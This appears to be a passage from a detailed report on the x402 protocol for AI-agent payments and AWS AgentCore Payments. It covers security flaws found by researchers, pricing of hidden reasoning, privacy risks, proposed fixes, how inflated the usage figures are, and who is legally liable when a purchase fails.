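In each of the 50 rounds, the researchers sent 20 copies of a paid request at the same time. Three rounds produced two deliveries for one payment, and none produced more. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that double delivery can occur with the main facilitator on a live network.

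Some sellers' systems do much worse. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent the same payment 1,000 times to a service on Base's test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 answers and collected only one payment, of $0.001. A seller running the same software on the main network would have given away 247 answers.

In both studies, the blockchain correctly processed the payment only once, but the seller had already sent the extra deliveries. Such losses are hard to measure from outside because the ledger shows one payment whether the seller delivered once or 248 times.

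Sellers can also give away paid content even when no payment is repeated. Many websites store temporary copies of pages to serve them faster. When Li and colleagues set up a common web server to do this with paid content, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored copy. Adding a standard instruction not to store the page reduced this number to zero, but none of the three software kits they audited added it automatically.

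#### Using more than the allowance

The 97.76% figure comes from an AI service built with tools from Thirdweb, a blockchain software company. The buyer authorized up to one cent and sent 50 requests at once. The service checked each request against the same unspent allowance and answered all 50. It delivered about 4.7 cents' worth of text but collected about a tenth of a cent, from four payments.

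Ling and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the exhausted allowance caused the 46 failed payments. The four successful payments used only about a tenth of the allowance, and an average answer cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the allowance could have covered several more. Something else must have blocked some of the payments, so fixing the allowance alone might not have recovered all the money the seller lost.

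AWS added support for upto after these tests. In Coinbase's version of the scheme, each authorization works only once, so a buyer shouldn't be able to keep drawing on one allowance as in the Thirdweb test. But the scheme doesn't set any money aside. Suppose two agents share a wallet that holds $1, and each signs for up to $1 at the same time. Both payments could pass the check, but the wallet can't cover both, so the seller could lose money without anyone trying to cheat it. AgentCore's spending limits wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each session has its own budget.

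#### Delivering faster than the seller can settle

To protect the system from overload, the Thirdweb service's default settings allowed only ten settlements per second, but they put no matching limit on new requests. When the researchers sent 50 requests in a second, the service answered all 50 but collected payment for only five. The sensible fix is to apply the limit before the work starts, so that an overloaded seller turns customers away instead of serving them for free.

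### Whose systems failed, and what vendors fixed

None of these researchers tested AgentCore. Ling and colleagues mention AWS only as a company that has adopted x402. AgentCore works on the buyer's side, while most of the flaws are in sellers' and facilitators' software. A company that uses AgentCore to buy data therefore wouldn't bear most of these losses, but a company that sells data to agents could.

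Facilitators other than Coinbase and Thirdweb have problems too. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions, and every one broke at least one of eight security rules. Fourteen failed to reject some payments that were worthless or couldn't settle, which wastes the facilitator's money on gas. One high-volume facilitator had a flaw that could have let an attacker take tokens from its account.

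These results show weaknesses more often than proven thefts. In two cases, Wang and colleagues confirmed a way to get service without paying. They rated ten others as high-risk without confirming them, partly because they didn't want to attack real shops. Failed settlements cost facilitators only about $5,800 in gas, out of more than $202,000 spent on all x402 settlements in the study.

Vendors have fixed some of the problems. Facilitators acknowledged the findings of Wang and colleagues, and several, including Coinbase, made changes. An early version of Coinbase's seller software for Flask, a Python web framework, released content as soon as a payment passed the check, even if settlement later failed.

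Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026, but mention no reply from either. They note that x402's developers adopted a partial fix in March 2026, the short-term record that catches reused Solana payments. Each entry in the record lasts 120 seconds. According to x402, this protection is on by default in TypeScript and Python, but developers who use Go have to set it up, and sellers who settle payments themselves have to build their own.

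GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-qr2g-p6q7-w82m* (2026) appeared the day after developers adopted the Solana fix and probably concerns the same problem. It warns sellers who accept Solana payments through a facilitator running outdated x402 software, but says users' keys and funds are not at risk.

### Why one price can't cover hidden work

Many AI models reason at length before they answer. The seller pays for the computing this takes, but the buyer may never see the reasoning. Two answers that look identical can therefore cost very different amounts to produce. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based only on the visible answer can't be close to the cost of both.

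Suppose equal visible answers can cost the seller either 1 cent or 9 cents. The seller has to choose one price for both:

| Price | Overcharge on the 1-cent answer | Undercharge on the 9-cent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | None | 9 times |
| 3 cents | 3 times | 3 times |
| 5 cents | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 cents | 9 times | None |

If the price is P cents, the buyer of the 1-cent answer pays P times its cost, and the 9-cent answer costs 9/P times its price. These two factors always multiply to 9, so they can't both be less than 3. At any price, either the buyer of the cheap answer overpays or the seller undercharges for the expensive one by at least a factor of three. More generally, the larger factor is at least the square root of the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest.

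This result concerns the worst single sale, but most sellers care more about their total. If half the answers cost the seller 1 cent and half cost 9, a seller that charges 5 cents breaks even. At 3 cents, the price that minimizes the worst factor, it would lose 20 cents on every ten answers. But if buyers learn which questions are expensive to answer and send only those, a seller charging 5 cents would lose 40 cents on every ten answers.

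It is uncertain how large the problem is in practice. Ling and colleagues estimate that a hostile buyer could raise the cost of an answer from o3, an older OpenAI model, by a factor of 3,213. But part of that increase comes from making the visible answer 210 times longer, and a seller that charges by length would bill for the extra text. Based on other published research, they estimate 14.3 hidden reasoning tokens (small pieces of text) for each visible one. At that ratio, the theorem guarantees an error of at least a factor of 3.9. This is still a serious problem for a business with thin margins, but it is much smaller than a factor of 3,213.

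#### What upto changes

The upto scheme can avoid this problem because the price doesn't have to depend on the visible answer. A buyer could sign for a maximum of 10 cents, and the seller could take 1 cent for the easy answer and 9 cents for the hard one. This works only if the seller counts the hidden reasoning. If the seller charges by the length of the visible answer, as in the upto services that Ling and colleagues describe, the theorem still applies.

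Counting the hidden reasoning protects the seller, but the buyer can't check the bill. A dishonest seller could charge 9 cents for the 1-cent answer and claim that the model had done a lot of hidden reasoning. Researchers have developed ways to audit hidden reasoning, including one cited by Ling and colleagues that detected 94.7% of inflated counts. However, x402 doesn't require sellers to use any of them.

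Ling and colleagues surveyed Coinbase's catalogue in June 2026 and found up to 2,835 listings for work whose cost varies, such as research or writing code. Almost all had a fixed price, and only 12 of the AI services among them used upto, a scheme that lets agents pay by usage. AWS supports upto, but agents can use it only with sellers that offer it.

### When the buyer pays and gets nothing

A dishonest seller can cheat a buyer without any technical skill by settling the payment and sending nothing, or sending an empty file. An honest seller may do the same by accident if its server crashes between settlement and delivery.

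A seller can also receive a payment without recognizing it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a live service on Base's test network. They submitted a copy of a buyer's payment proof to the blockchain before the seller's facilitator did. The buyer's 0.0001 test USDC went to the seller, because the signature fixes the payee. The facilitator's attempt then failed because the authorization had already been used, so the seller refused the request with another 402 reply.

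Whoever interferes doesn't get the money, so they have little reason to do this except sabotage. They would also need to see the proof, which encryption normally hides from outsiders, though companies that route or log the seller's traffic may be able to see it. x402's contract for upto payments prevents this by accepting a payment only from the facilitator the buyer named, but EIP-3009 payments have no such check.

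Ordinary delays may be a more common cause. Ling and colleagues point out that a facilitator can stop waiting and report a failure while the transfer is still pending. If the transfer then goes through, the seller has the money but its records show an unpaid request.

An agent that receives a second 402 reply therefore shouldn't assume it still has its money. It can send the same proof again without paying twice. But a new proof from AgentCore would have a different nonce, so both payments could settle and the buyer could pay $2.40 for one $1.20 report.

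The application should first wait for the old authorization to expire, which takes up to five minutes in AWS's example, and then check the blockchain for the transfer. If the transfer went through, the buyer can at least show the seller the transaction. For a half-cent call, it's probably better to risk paying twice than to make the agent wait five minutes.

### What a payment can reveal about the user

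An x402 payment can also reveal personal information. The agent may send the item's web address, a description and a reason for the purchase along with the payment. Stantchev (2026) warns in *Hardening x402* that these can contain names, email addresses or account numbers, and that both the seller and the facilitator receive them before the payment settles. For example, an agent that buys a medical record from an address ending in "/records/john-smith/summary" reveals to the facilitator whose record it wants.

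The seller usually needs the address to find the record, while the facilitator has less need for it. Stantchev notes that neither the seller nor the facilitator typically has an agreement with the agent's operator about how it may use the data. Stantchev also describes the address as part of what the agent signs, but Ling and colleagues found that it is sent alongside the signature. The facilitator can read it in either case. An EIP-3009 payment doesn't put the address on the public blockchain, because the transfer has no field for it.

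Stantchev built a filter that removes personal information from these fields before the agent sends them. In tests, it found every email address, card number, bank account number and US Social Security number, but only 55% of names. It missed names especially often in web addresses, where "john-smith" has no capital letters or surrounding sentence to mark it as a name.

The filter added less than six milliseconds to 99% of payments, so speed isn't a good reason to leave it out. But developers shouldn't rely on it to catch names. They could avoid part of the problem by using random customer numbers instead of names in web addresses.

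Stantchev tested the filter on 2,000 invented records and assumed that 36% of them would contain personal information. The results therefore give some evidence of how well the filter works, but not of how often real agents leak such information.

### Repairs and what they cost

#### Binding the payment to the request

Ling and colleagues propose that the buyer also sign a digest of the full request, similar to the digest that MPP lets sellers add to a challenge. The seller could then refuse a payment for one report if someone attached it to a request for another.

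This would be hard to add to x402 because USDC's contract takes the six fields of EIP-3009, so developers would presumably need a second signature or an additional contract. Wallets, facilitators and sellers would all have to support the change before buyers could rely on it.

Binding also doesn't stop a buyer from using one payment to get the same report twice. To prevent that, the seller or facilitator has to record each payment before delivery and reject repeats. The check took about 12 milliseconds in a test by Ling and colleagues. If a seller has several servers, they must share the record, or a buyer could use the same payment once on each.

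#### Waiting for the money

A seller can avoid most unpaid deliveries by holding back the result until the payment settles, as x402's standard sequence already requires. With AI answers, the user then can't read the text as the model writes it. The seller still pays for the computing if the payment fails, but a buyer who would get nothing has little reason to make it fail.

Li and colleagues recommend waiting longer for expensive items, because a blockchain occasionally drops a recent transaction. They suggest waiting for three more blocks for items under $1 and 12 for items over $10. In their simulation, the median wait was 6 seconds for three blocks and 25 seconds for 12. At 6 seconds per call, an agent that made 1,000 calls under $1 one after another would wait about 100 minutes in total.

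Waiting is probably too cautious for half-cent calls. Li and colleagues found that sellers who didn't wait lost up to 5.18% of payments, but they assumed a 5% chance that the blockchain would drop each payment. They saw no dropped payments on the test network during the study.

The seller can also collect payment in stages while the model writes. Ling and colleagues combined this with other defenses and settled after every 1,000 tokens, which limited the loss from an interrupted answer to a tenth of a cent. The combined system added 28 milliseconds to a typical request and 29.5% to the gas cost. None of 500 test requests got past it, although at least 100 were ordinary questions. If each stage needed a new signature, a buyer with a Coinbase wallet could pay half a cent to protect the seller from losing a tenth of a cent.

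#### Reserving the buyer's money

A contract could protect the seller by locking the buyer's maximum payment before work starts. The buyer couldn't spend that money elsewhere while the seller worked, so the seller would no longer risk working unpaid. If the maximum is 10 cents and the answer costs 4 cents, the contract would pay the seller 4 cents and return 6 to the buyer.

This requires at least two blockchain transactions instead of one and makes the agent wait for the first. It also ties up money. An agent with $10 that made 100 such requests at once would have nothing left to spend until some of them finished, even though the answers cost only $4 in total. Ling and colleagues suggest reserving money once for a whole series of requests, which would spread the overhead across them.

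#### Escrow that depends on delivery

Locking the money helps the buyer only if the seller must deliver before collecting it. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, point out that none of x402's three payment schemes has a hold that ends if the seller fails to deliver. They propose such a hold for hotels, physical goods and other larger purchases, based on an escrow contract that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025.

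Suppose an agent books a $150 hotel room. The money goes into escrow, and the hotel must confirm the booking by a deadline. Once it confirms, an intermediary called the operator releases the money to the hotel. If the hotel doesn't confirm in time, the buyer can take the money back when the hold expires, even if the operator is no longer responding. The confirmation deadline falls before the hold expires so that the hotel never confirms a room just as the buyer reclaims the payment.

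The buyer and the hotel both have to trust the operator to report deliveries honestly. The operator relies on a message from the hotel's booking system. That message can show that the system recorded a reservation, but not that the hotel will have a room ready. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which would be the first operator, and they have not yet published measured results. The arrangement seems worthwhile for booking a hotel room but excessive for buying a weather forecast.

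#### Trusted hardware

In *A402*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to provide a fair exchange for small payments. The buyer puts money in escrow once, then makes many purchases without using the blockchain for each. The seller runs its service in a protected area of a processor, which even the seller can't tamper with. Cryptography ties the payment to the result, so the seller can complete the payment only by running the service and releasing the result.

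Their prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with a delay of about 0.35 seconds. Sellers would have to move their services onto suitable hardware, and everyone would have to trust its manufacturer. Li, Wang and colleagues also leave out attacks that extract secrets by observing how the processor behaves, a known weakness of such hardware.

Even if the hardware works perfectly, it can prove only that the seller ran the agreed program and delivered the output. If the program is designed to return a page of statistics that are free to the public, the buyer will still pay $1.20 for that page.

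## How much the system is used

When AWS launched the preview in May 2026, Coinbase reported that x402 had already processed more than 169 million payments between roughly 590,000 buyers and 100,000 sellers, according to Blockport's *AWS lets AI agents pay with USDC via Coinbase, Stripe*. Those figures suggest a large market, but the number of payments is only one of four measures of use:

- **Services listed:** what agents could buy
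- **Payments settled:** how many transfers a blockchain recorded
- **Money moved:** what those transfers add up to
- **Independent purchases:** payments from a buyer to a seller that the buyer doesn't control

If someone listed 50 copies of a weather service and passed the same dollar among their own wallets 1,000 times, the totals would rise by 50 services, 1,000 payments and $1,000, even though nobody else had bought anything.

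### Services for sale

AWS said in May that the x402 Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue, gave agents access to more than 10,000 endpoints. By June, the catalogue had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base. That count comes from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, the July 2026 study in which Ling and colleagues also estimated facilitators' gas costs. They checked how many sellers were behind the listings and what those sellers had earned:

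| | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Different payment addresses in those listings | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had ever earned at least $10 | 249 |

Part of the first drop is harmless, because a company that sells 500 kinds of data could reasonably list each one separately. But two websites that generate listings from templates accounted for 77% of the catalogue and had earned a combined total of about $2,234. If the ratio of payment addresses to listings was the same in May, AWS's 10,000 endpoints led to only about 320 payment addresses. The ratio may have been higher then, because the two websites could have added many of their listings later.

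A seller can pay itself a cent to test its software, so a single payment is weak evidence of real use. The median total received by the 624 addresses with any payments was $3.96. The $10 threshold is arbitrary, but other thresholds lead to a similar conclusion. 423 addresses had earned at least $1, and 97 had earned at least $100.

Many of the listed services may also have stopped working. Ling and colleagues sent a request to each of the 910 hosts in the Base listings, and only 474 replied with a demand for payment. The number of working hosts is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers tried only one endpoint per host, with the simplest kind of web request.

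AWS's curated catalogue should spare agents some of these dead ends, but AWS didn't give its size in the August notice.

Public lists of agents have the same problem. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and publishing reviews of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registered agents on three networks by mid-May. Only 15% of those on Base, and 3% or 4% on the other two networks, had a valid registration file with at least one service address. About 91% of the reviewers on Base showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Faking or ruining a reputation there typically cost less than a cent, so catalogues that rely on social proof, as AWS's does, may be open to similar manipulation.

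### How AWS and Coinbase are recruiting sellers

On June 15, AWS (2026) announced a tool that lets websites charge AI bots and agents for access. It is part of AWS WAF, a firewall that filters requests to a website, and works only for sites that use CloudFront, AWS's network for delivering web pages. The site owner sets a price in USDC and enters a wallet address. When a bot requests a paid page, the firewall sends the 402 reply, checks the payment and delivers the page, so the owner doesn't have to write any software.

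The firewall recognizes more than 650 kinds of AI bot, according to the longer blog post from AWS. It classes a bot as verified if a cryptographic signature or a known network address confirms who runs it. A newspaper could admit a verified search engine for free, charge other verified agents a cent per article and block all other bots. Coinbase's facilitator settles the payments. AWS takes no share of the revenue but charges its usual firewall fees. AWS said in June that support for Stripe and MPP was "coming soon".

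AWS now has products for both buyers and sellers, so an agent with an AgentCore wallet can buy an article from a site behind AWS's firewall. This could add many sellers, because any CloudFront customer can become one by changing some settings. It may not add many sales, though, because AI bots have been reading the pages for free and some will presumably leave if asked to pay. AWS says these bots make up more than half of web traffic for many content providers. Publishers who try charging them should quickly see how much they earn, since the tool includes a revenue dashboard.

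Coinbase has been recruiting ordinary businesses to accept payments from AI agents. On August 11, it added a feature to Coinbase Business that lets merchants do so, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).

Sales through a merchant tool aren't necessarily sales to agents. Coinbase's payment software for merchants also supports a checkout on Base that holds the buyer's money in escrow. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, found in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) that merchants collected 168,413 payments through this checkout in August and refunded only 70. One company processed most of these payments, handling $5.3 million for 26 merchants and charging them a 1% fee. Its payments averaged about $32, which looks more like people shopping than agents buying API calls.

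### 136.7 million payments

Blockchains don't label x402 payments, so anyone who counts them has to choose a rule for identifying them. Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers on Base that used the EIP-3009 signature and came through one of 30 known facilitators. Over the 280 days from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026, they found 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,384, an average of about 32 cents each. Using a looser rule, they found another 49.5 million payments on Solana, worth $9.0 million.

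The choice of rule affects the total value of payments far more than their number. Without the facilitator condition, the Base total grows by only 3.6 million payments, but its value rises to $772 million. People also use EIP-3009 for large transfers unrelated to x402.

#### How the researchers grouped the wallets

The payments came from 491,587 wallets, but one person or company can own thousands of wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where each wallet's money came from. They linked wallets that paid the same recipient if one account had funded them all and had funded almost nobody else. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses shared an unusual ending, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They didn't link wallets just because an exchange had funded them, since an exchange serves many unrelated customers.

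In the largest group, for example, one account gave 337 wallets either $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments, nearly a quarter of all the payments in the study, to an address that belongs to lnpay, a payment service. Of the $415,765 that reached the address, 98% went back to the account that had funded the wallets, leaving a net cost of about $6,900.

Ling and colleagues then sorted the payments into three groups:

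| | Share of payments | Money moved | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious:** a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| **Internal:** buyer and seller were in the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| **Unattributed:** the researchers found no link between buyer and seller | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

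Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of one another on November 28.

#### Why anyone would pay themselves

Public rankings of x402 services use the number of completed payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite the volume of x402 activity. An operator can therefore gain attention by making payments, and for much of the period this was almost free because facilitators paid the gas fees. Ling and colleagues don't claim to know any particular operator's motive.

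The monthly figures also look more like a few large campaigns than a growing customer base. Between October and November 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 118,764, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 541. By January, only 14,581 wallets were paying. The release of x402's second version in December had no visible effect on the number of payments.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

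Ling and colleagues calculate that independent purchases on Base were worth at most $20.3 million, which is all the money they couldn't prove was fictitious. That total includes the internal payments, in case some of them reflect real customers. Without them, the limit falls to $12.8 million.

The lower limit, $187,861, counts only unattributed payments to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue. The evidence of a real sale is strongest for these payments, because the seller publicly offered a service and the researchers found no link between the seller and the buyer. They come to about $670 a day.

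The two figures are lower and upper limits on the true total, not estimates of it. The lower limit leaves out every sale by a seller outside the catalogue, and the upper limit includes any self-dealing that the researchers failed to detect. The upper limit is more than 100 times the lower one, and the researchers give no reason to prefer the middle of the range to any other point.

The true total could in principle be below the lower limit of $187,861, because Ling and colleagues accept that failing to find a link between a wallet and a seller doesn't prove there is none. For example, if a seller in the catalogue bought $50,000 of its own service through wallets with no visible connection to it, that $50,000 would count as independent.

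Ling and colleagues also trained statistical models to classify the unattributed wallets by their behavior. The models flagged 88% of them as resembling artificial activity, but this result deserves little weight. The models were trained on 438 wallets that people had labelled after reading summaries of their activity, and a legitimate agent can look just like a script in such a summary. The researchers left the result out of their main figures for this reason.

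### Could an honest company look like a single operator?

A legitimate business could easily produce the pattern that Ling and colleagues call internal. Suppose a company sells a research app to 300 customers, who pay a monthly subscription by card. The company puts $5 of USDC in a wallet for each customer, and the customers' agents spend it on the company's own data service. Every week, the company refills the wallets with the money the data service took in. The customers and the research are real, but the blockchain shows one account funding 300 wallets that all send the money back.

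Excluding exchanges doesn't solve this problem, because the company's account funds only its own customers. As their other main safeguard, the researchers looked for a second sign that a group was linked, and they found at least one in each of the three largest internal groups. If every internal group without a second sign were independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%. Leaving out lnpay's group alone would reduce it to 62%.

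Those figures help show that the wallets belong together, but not what the grouping means. One of the extra signs for lnpay is that the money returned to the account that funded the wallets, which would also happen at the research company. If no money left the group, the method would class the research company's payments as fictitious. That mistake couldn't change the fictitious total much, because wallets paying themselves account for 20.13 of its 21.20 percentage points.

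The timing of payments gives some further evidence. Wallets that bought from catalogue services mostly followed a daily rhythm, as expected if people were setting tasks for their agents. Wallets in the linked groups typically paid at a nearly constant rate day and night, but an agent working for a person can also run through the night. About 7% of the wallets in the internal groups had a strong daily rhythm, so some of them may well have had people behind them.

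The internal payments are therefore poor evidence of independent sales, but calling them all fake would be wrong. Ling and colleagues make the same point when they define the group and compare it to a payment processor's internal accounts. In summarizing their results, they make the stronger claim that 85% of the payments are operators paying their own addresses, but the evidence supports their more cautious description.

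The method also can't identify services outside Coinbase's catalogue. About $12.6 million of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments went to recipients that weren't in it. Some of these could be private services, since a data vendor with existing customers can send them its API address and has little reason to list it in the catalogue. Others could be ordinary wallets that sell nothing. The researchers also used the catalogue as it stood in June, so they would have missed a seller that sold a lot in the autumn and then removed its listing.

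### How the industry reads the totals

Payment and crypto companies have known for some time that the raw totals are too high. Noah Levine, an investment partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, compared three figures for the same 30 days in early 2026. The x402 website reported $24 million in payments, while blockchain records showed about $3 million. An analyst at Artemis, a blockchain data company, then removed wallets that traded with themselves or cycled funds, which left $1.6 million.

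Levine is still optimistic in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Software companies sell web scraping, browser sessions and image generation through x402, and a developer can try one of these tools for a few cents without subscribing. Levine's best example is StableEnrich, which sells contact data to sales teams through their agents. Its users want leads and don't care how the payment works. Levine also argues that Coinbase, Stripe, Cloudflare and Google are betting on what the market could become, so its current size doesn't show that they are wrong. That may be right, but a16z invests in crypto companies, and big companies also build products that nobody uses.

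Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* draws on an analysis that Visa commissioned from Artemis. After removing artificial and test activity, it counts 109.6 million x402 payments worth $15.0 million up to April 21, 2026. It also reports that MPP settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks. Visa says the average payment under both protocols is a fraction of a cent, but its totals give averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP.

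OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report in which the trading firm Keyrock puts agents' payments at more than $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026. That is nearly five times Visa's total for almost the same period. These totals differ too much for a reader to measure growth by comparing an early figure from one company with a later figure from another.

Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, gives the most favorable reading. In its October report, the company found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The total value of payments can make usage look low in a system built for such small sums, since a million half-cent calls come to only $5,000.

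Chainalysis also found that new wallets start spending much sooner than they used to. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 that wait had shrunk to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis followed received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Eric Jardine, the company's head of research, expects exponential growth as more platforms accept agents' payments.

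The faster spending and repeat deposits could come from developers who use agents regularly, or from an operator running many linked wallets. In one of the linked groups that Ling and colleagues found, the money came back 16 seconds after the operator funded a wallet. Grigera Naón doesn't mention whether Chainalysis removed such groups. If it didn't, these patterns are weak evidence of how many separate customers there are.

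Chainalysis had been more cautious in the summer. When it marked 100 million payments on Base, it noted that growth had slowed in early 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

### What later counts found

Two analyses from September 2026 go beyond the period Ling and colleagues studied. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counts 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million, or 49% of the total. Ling and colleagues' upper limit is 46% of their total, so two quite different methods both exclude roughly half the money.

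Hodge then asked how much of the $25.6 million came from AI agents, a question that the July study didn't try to answer. An ordinary script can make x402 payments too, and it leaves the same record. Hodge applied two tests:

- **Permissive:** the wallet's payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size.
- **Strict:** the wallet also kept this up for months, and had either paid more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents.

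About 7.5% of the money, or $1.9 million, passes the permissive test, and about 0.6%, or $150,000, passes the strict one. AWS's research agent would pass the permissive test because the prices of its three sources vary and average less than a dollar. An agent that bought the same 50-cent query every morning would fail, even if a language model decided each time whether to buy it. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents like this, so even 7.5% could be too low.

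Bitquery counted a larger total, $2.59 billion in 18.3 million payments on five networks in August alone, but it included every EIP-3009 payment, whether or not it was related to x402. About 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains.

Bitquery's count of small payments is more useful. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of the payments it attributed to agents. In one, on Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen addresses. In the other, on Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each to a single address in 52 days. The other agent payments totaled about 2.2 million a month among thousands of buyers and sellers.

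The wallet on Base paid 183,820 different prices, as one would expect from a customer buying AI answers priced by length. It could be one of the best customers any x402 seller has, or the buyer and the seller could be the same company, and the blockchain records don't show which.

Bitquery also compared sellers on Base from one month to the next:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
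|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

About 1,000 sellers therefore received at least ten payments in July and were still receiving them in August. This is probably the best sign of lasting activity in any of the counts, although some of these sellers may be selling to themselves, and others may be taking payments unrelated to x402. The median seller on Base took in only $2.50 in August.

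### What the figures cannot show about AWS

None of these analyses measures how much people use AgentCore Payments. The period that Ling and colleagues studied ended 47 days after AWS launched the preview and eight weeks before general availability, so their low figures can't show that the finished service lacks customers.

The later x402 counts don't show how much AgentCore is used, because an x402 payment contains nothing that identifies AgentCore. If a developer moved an agent from their own software to AgentCore and kept buying from the same sellers, the new payments would look the same as the old ones. Purchases through the November checkout extension won't appear in x402 counts.

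AWS is in a much better position to know how many payments went through, because it already counts calls to ProcessPayment for billing and would only have to match them with settlements. The August notice about general availability has no usage figures. Coinbase cited 169 million payments at AWS's launch, but that total is for the whole protocol, and nearly all of those payments must have come before AgentCore could make one.

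AWS comes closest to giving a usage figure when it credits t54, the company that scores sellers, with 20 million payments. Ling and colleagues placed activity connected with t54 in a linked group that made 29.5 million payments, of which only 272,779, or 0.9%, went to anyone outside the group. About 70% of the group's paying wallets made their first payment on the same day.

The two counts may cover different payments, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about t54's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. T54 could have real customers whose purchases appear on the blockchain as transfers within one group. But AWS's count of 20 million payments would be much better evidence of demand if AWS also said how many separate customers had made them.

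## Legal responsibility for an agent's payments

Suppose someone uses a research app for their own savings, and the app's agent has $10 left to spend in its session. The agent pays a seller $8 in USDC for a market dataset. The payment settles, but the dataset never arrives. The agent stayed within its budget and the wallet provider had permission to sign, so AgentCore Payments worked as AWS designed it to.

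The user's best legal claim is against the seller, which took money for something it didn't deliver. Unfortunately, the seller may also be the hardest party to reach. The payment identifies it only by a wallet address, and whoever owns that address could be anonymous or in another country. The user can find the other companies more easily but has weaker claims against them:

| Who might owe the $8 | The user's argument | Main obstacle |
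|---|---|---|
| Seller | It broke its promise to deliver | Finding it, and the cost of a claim |
| Developer | It broke its own terms or was careless | It may have done nothing wrong |
| Coinbase or Privy | It signed the payment | It had permission to sign |
| Facilitator | It submitted the payment | It works for the seller and did its job |
| AWS | It requested the signature | It has no contract with the user about the payment |

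A lawsuit makes little sense even against a seller with a known address. In California, for example, filing the smallest type of small claim costs $30.

### The contracts behind the payment

In its service terms, AWS (2026) describes AgentCore Payments as passing messages between agents, wallet providers and sellers. AWS takes no responsibility for the wallet or the money in it. The developer must make sure transactions are accurate and authorized, add safeguards such as human review where appropriate, and get any licences the application needs. The developer is also "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability".

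That clause divides responsibility between AWS and the developer. It doesn't entitle the user to $8 from the developer, because the user isn't a party to the contract. It also doesn't stop the user from suing AWS for negligence, but the user would have to explain what AWS should have done differently with a valid request to pay $8.

The clause dates from the May launch. According to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), a log of changes to the terms, AWS removed the word "Preview" from this section in September and made no other substantive changes. The label mattered because AWS limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it over the previous 12 months. AWS charges nothing for AgentCore Payments, so a developer who lost money through a fault in the preview might have recovered nothing. The log's last entry is from October 14, so AWS may have added terms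 for the checkout extension since then.

The wallet providers also pass most of the risk to the developer. Under Coinbase's (2024) developer terms, which predate x402 and may have changed since, the developer and its users bear the risk of losing their digital assets. If a user sues Coinbase over the developer's app, the developer must cover the claim and Coinbase's legal fees. If a user won an $8 claim that cost Coinbase $2,000 to defend, the developer could therefore owe $2,008.

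The same terms require the developer to give users a free way to contact support, which is probably the most useful clause for someone missing $8. However, the user can't enforce it, because the terms give no rights to third parties.

Under Privy's *Developer terms of service* (2025), the developer must get users' consent to delegated signing and explain accurately how it works. The developer must also cover Privy's losses from any claim about delegated signing. Privy caps its own liability for the developer's direct losses at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so the cap would be zero for an app within the free allowance. Disputes go to individual arbitration in New York, and the loser pays the winner's costs.

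The user's most important contract is with the developer, and its terms vary by app. For example, they might promise refunds for failed purchases or exclude them. If a developer told users that its agent bought only from approved sellers, and the agent then paid $8 to an unapproved one, the user could also complain that the description was misleading.

It may be unclear who bought the dataset. AWS defines the end user as the person whose money the agent spends and for whom it acts, which suggests that the user is the buyer. But if the developer buys data to make its own product, a court might treat the developer as the seller's customer. The user's complaint would then be that the app failed to produce the promised research.

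### Getting the money back

If the agent had bought the dataset from an ordinary shop through the checkout extension, using the user's credit card, the user could recover the money much more easily. The shop's existing dispute process would apply, and the federal Fair Credit Billing Act treats a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as a billing error. The user would have 60 days after the card issuer sent the statement to report the error in writing. The issuer would then have to resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days, and the user could withhold the $8 in the meantime.

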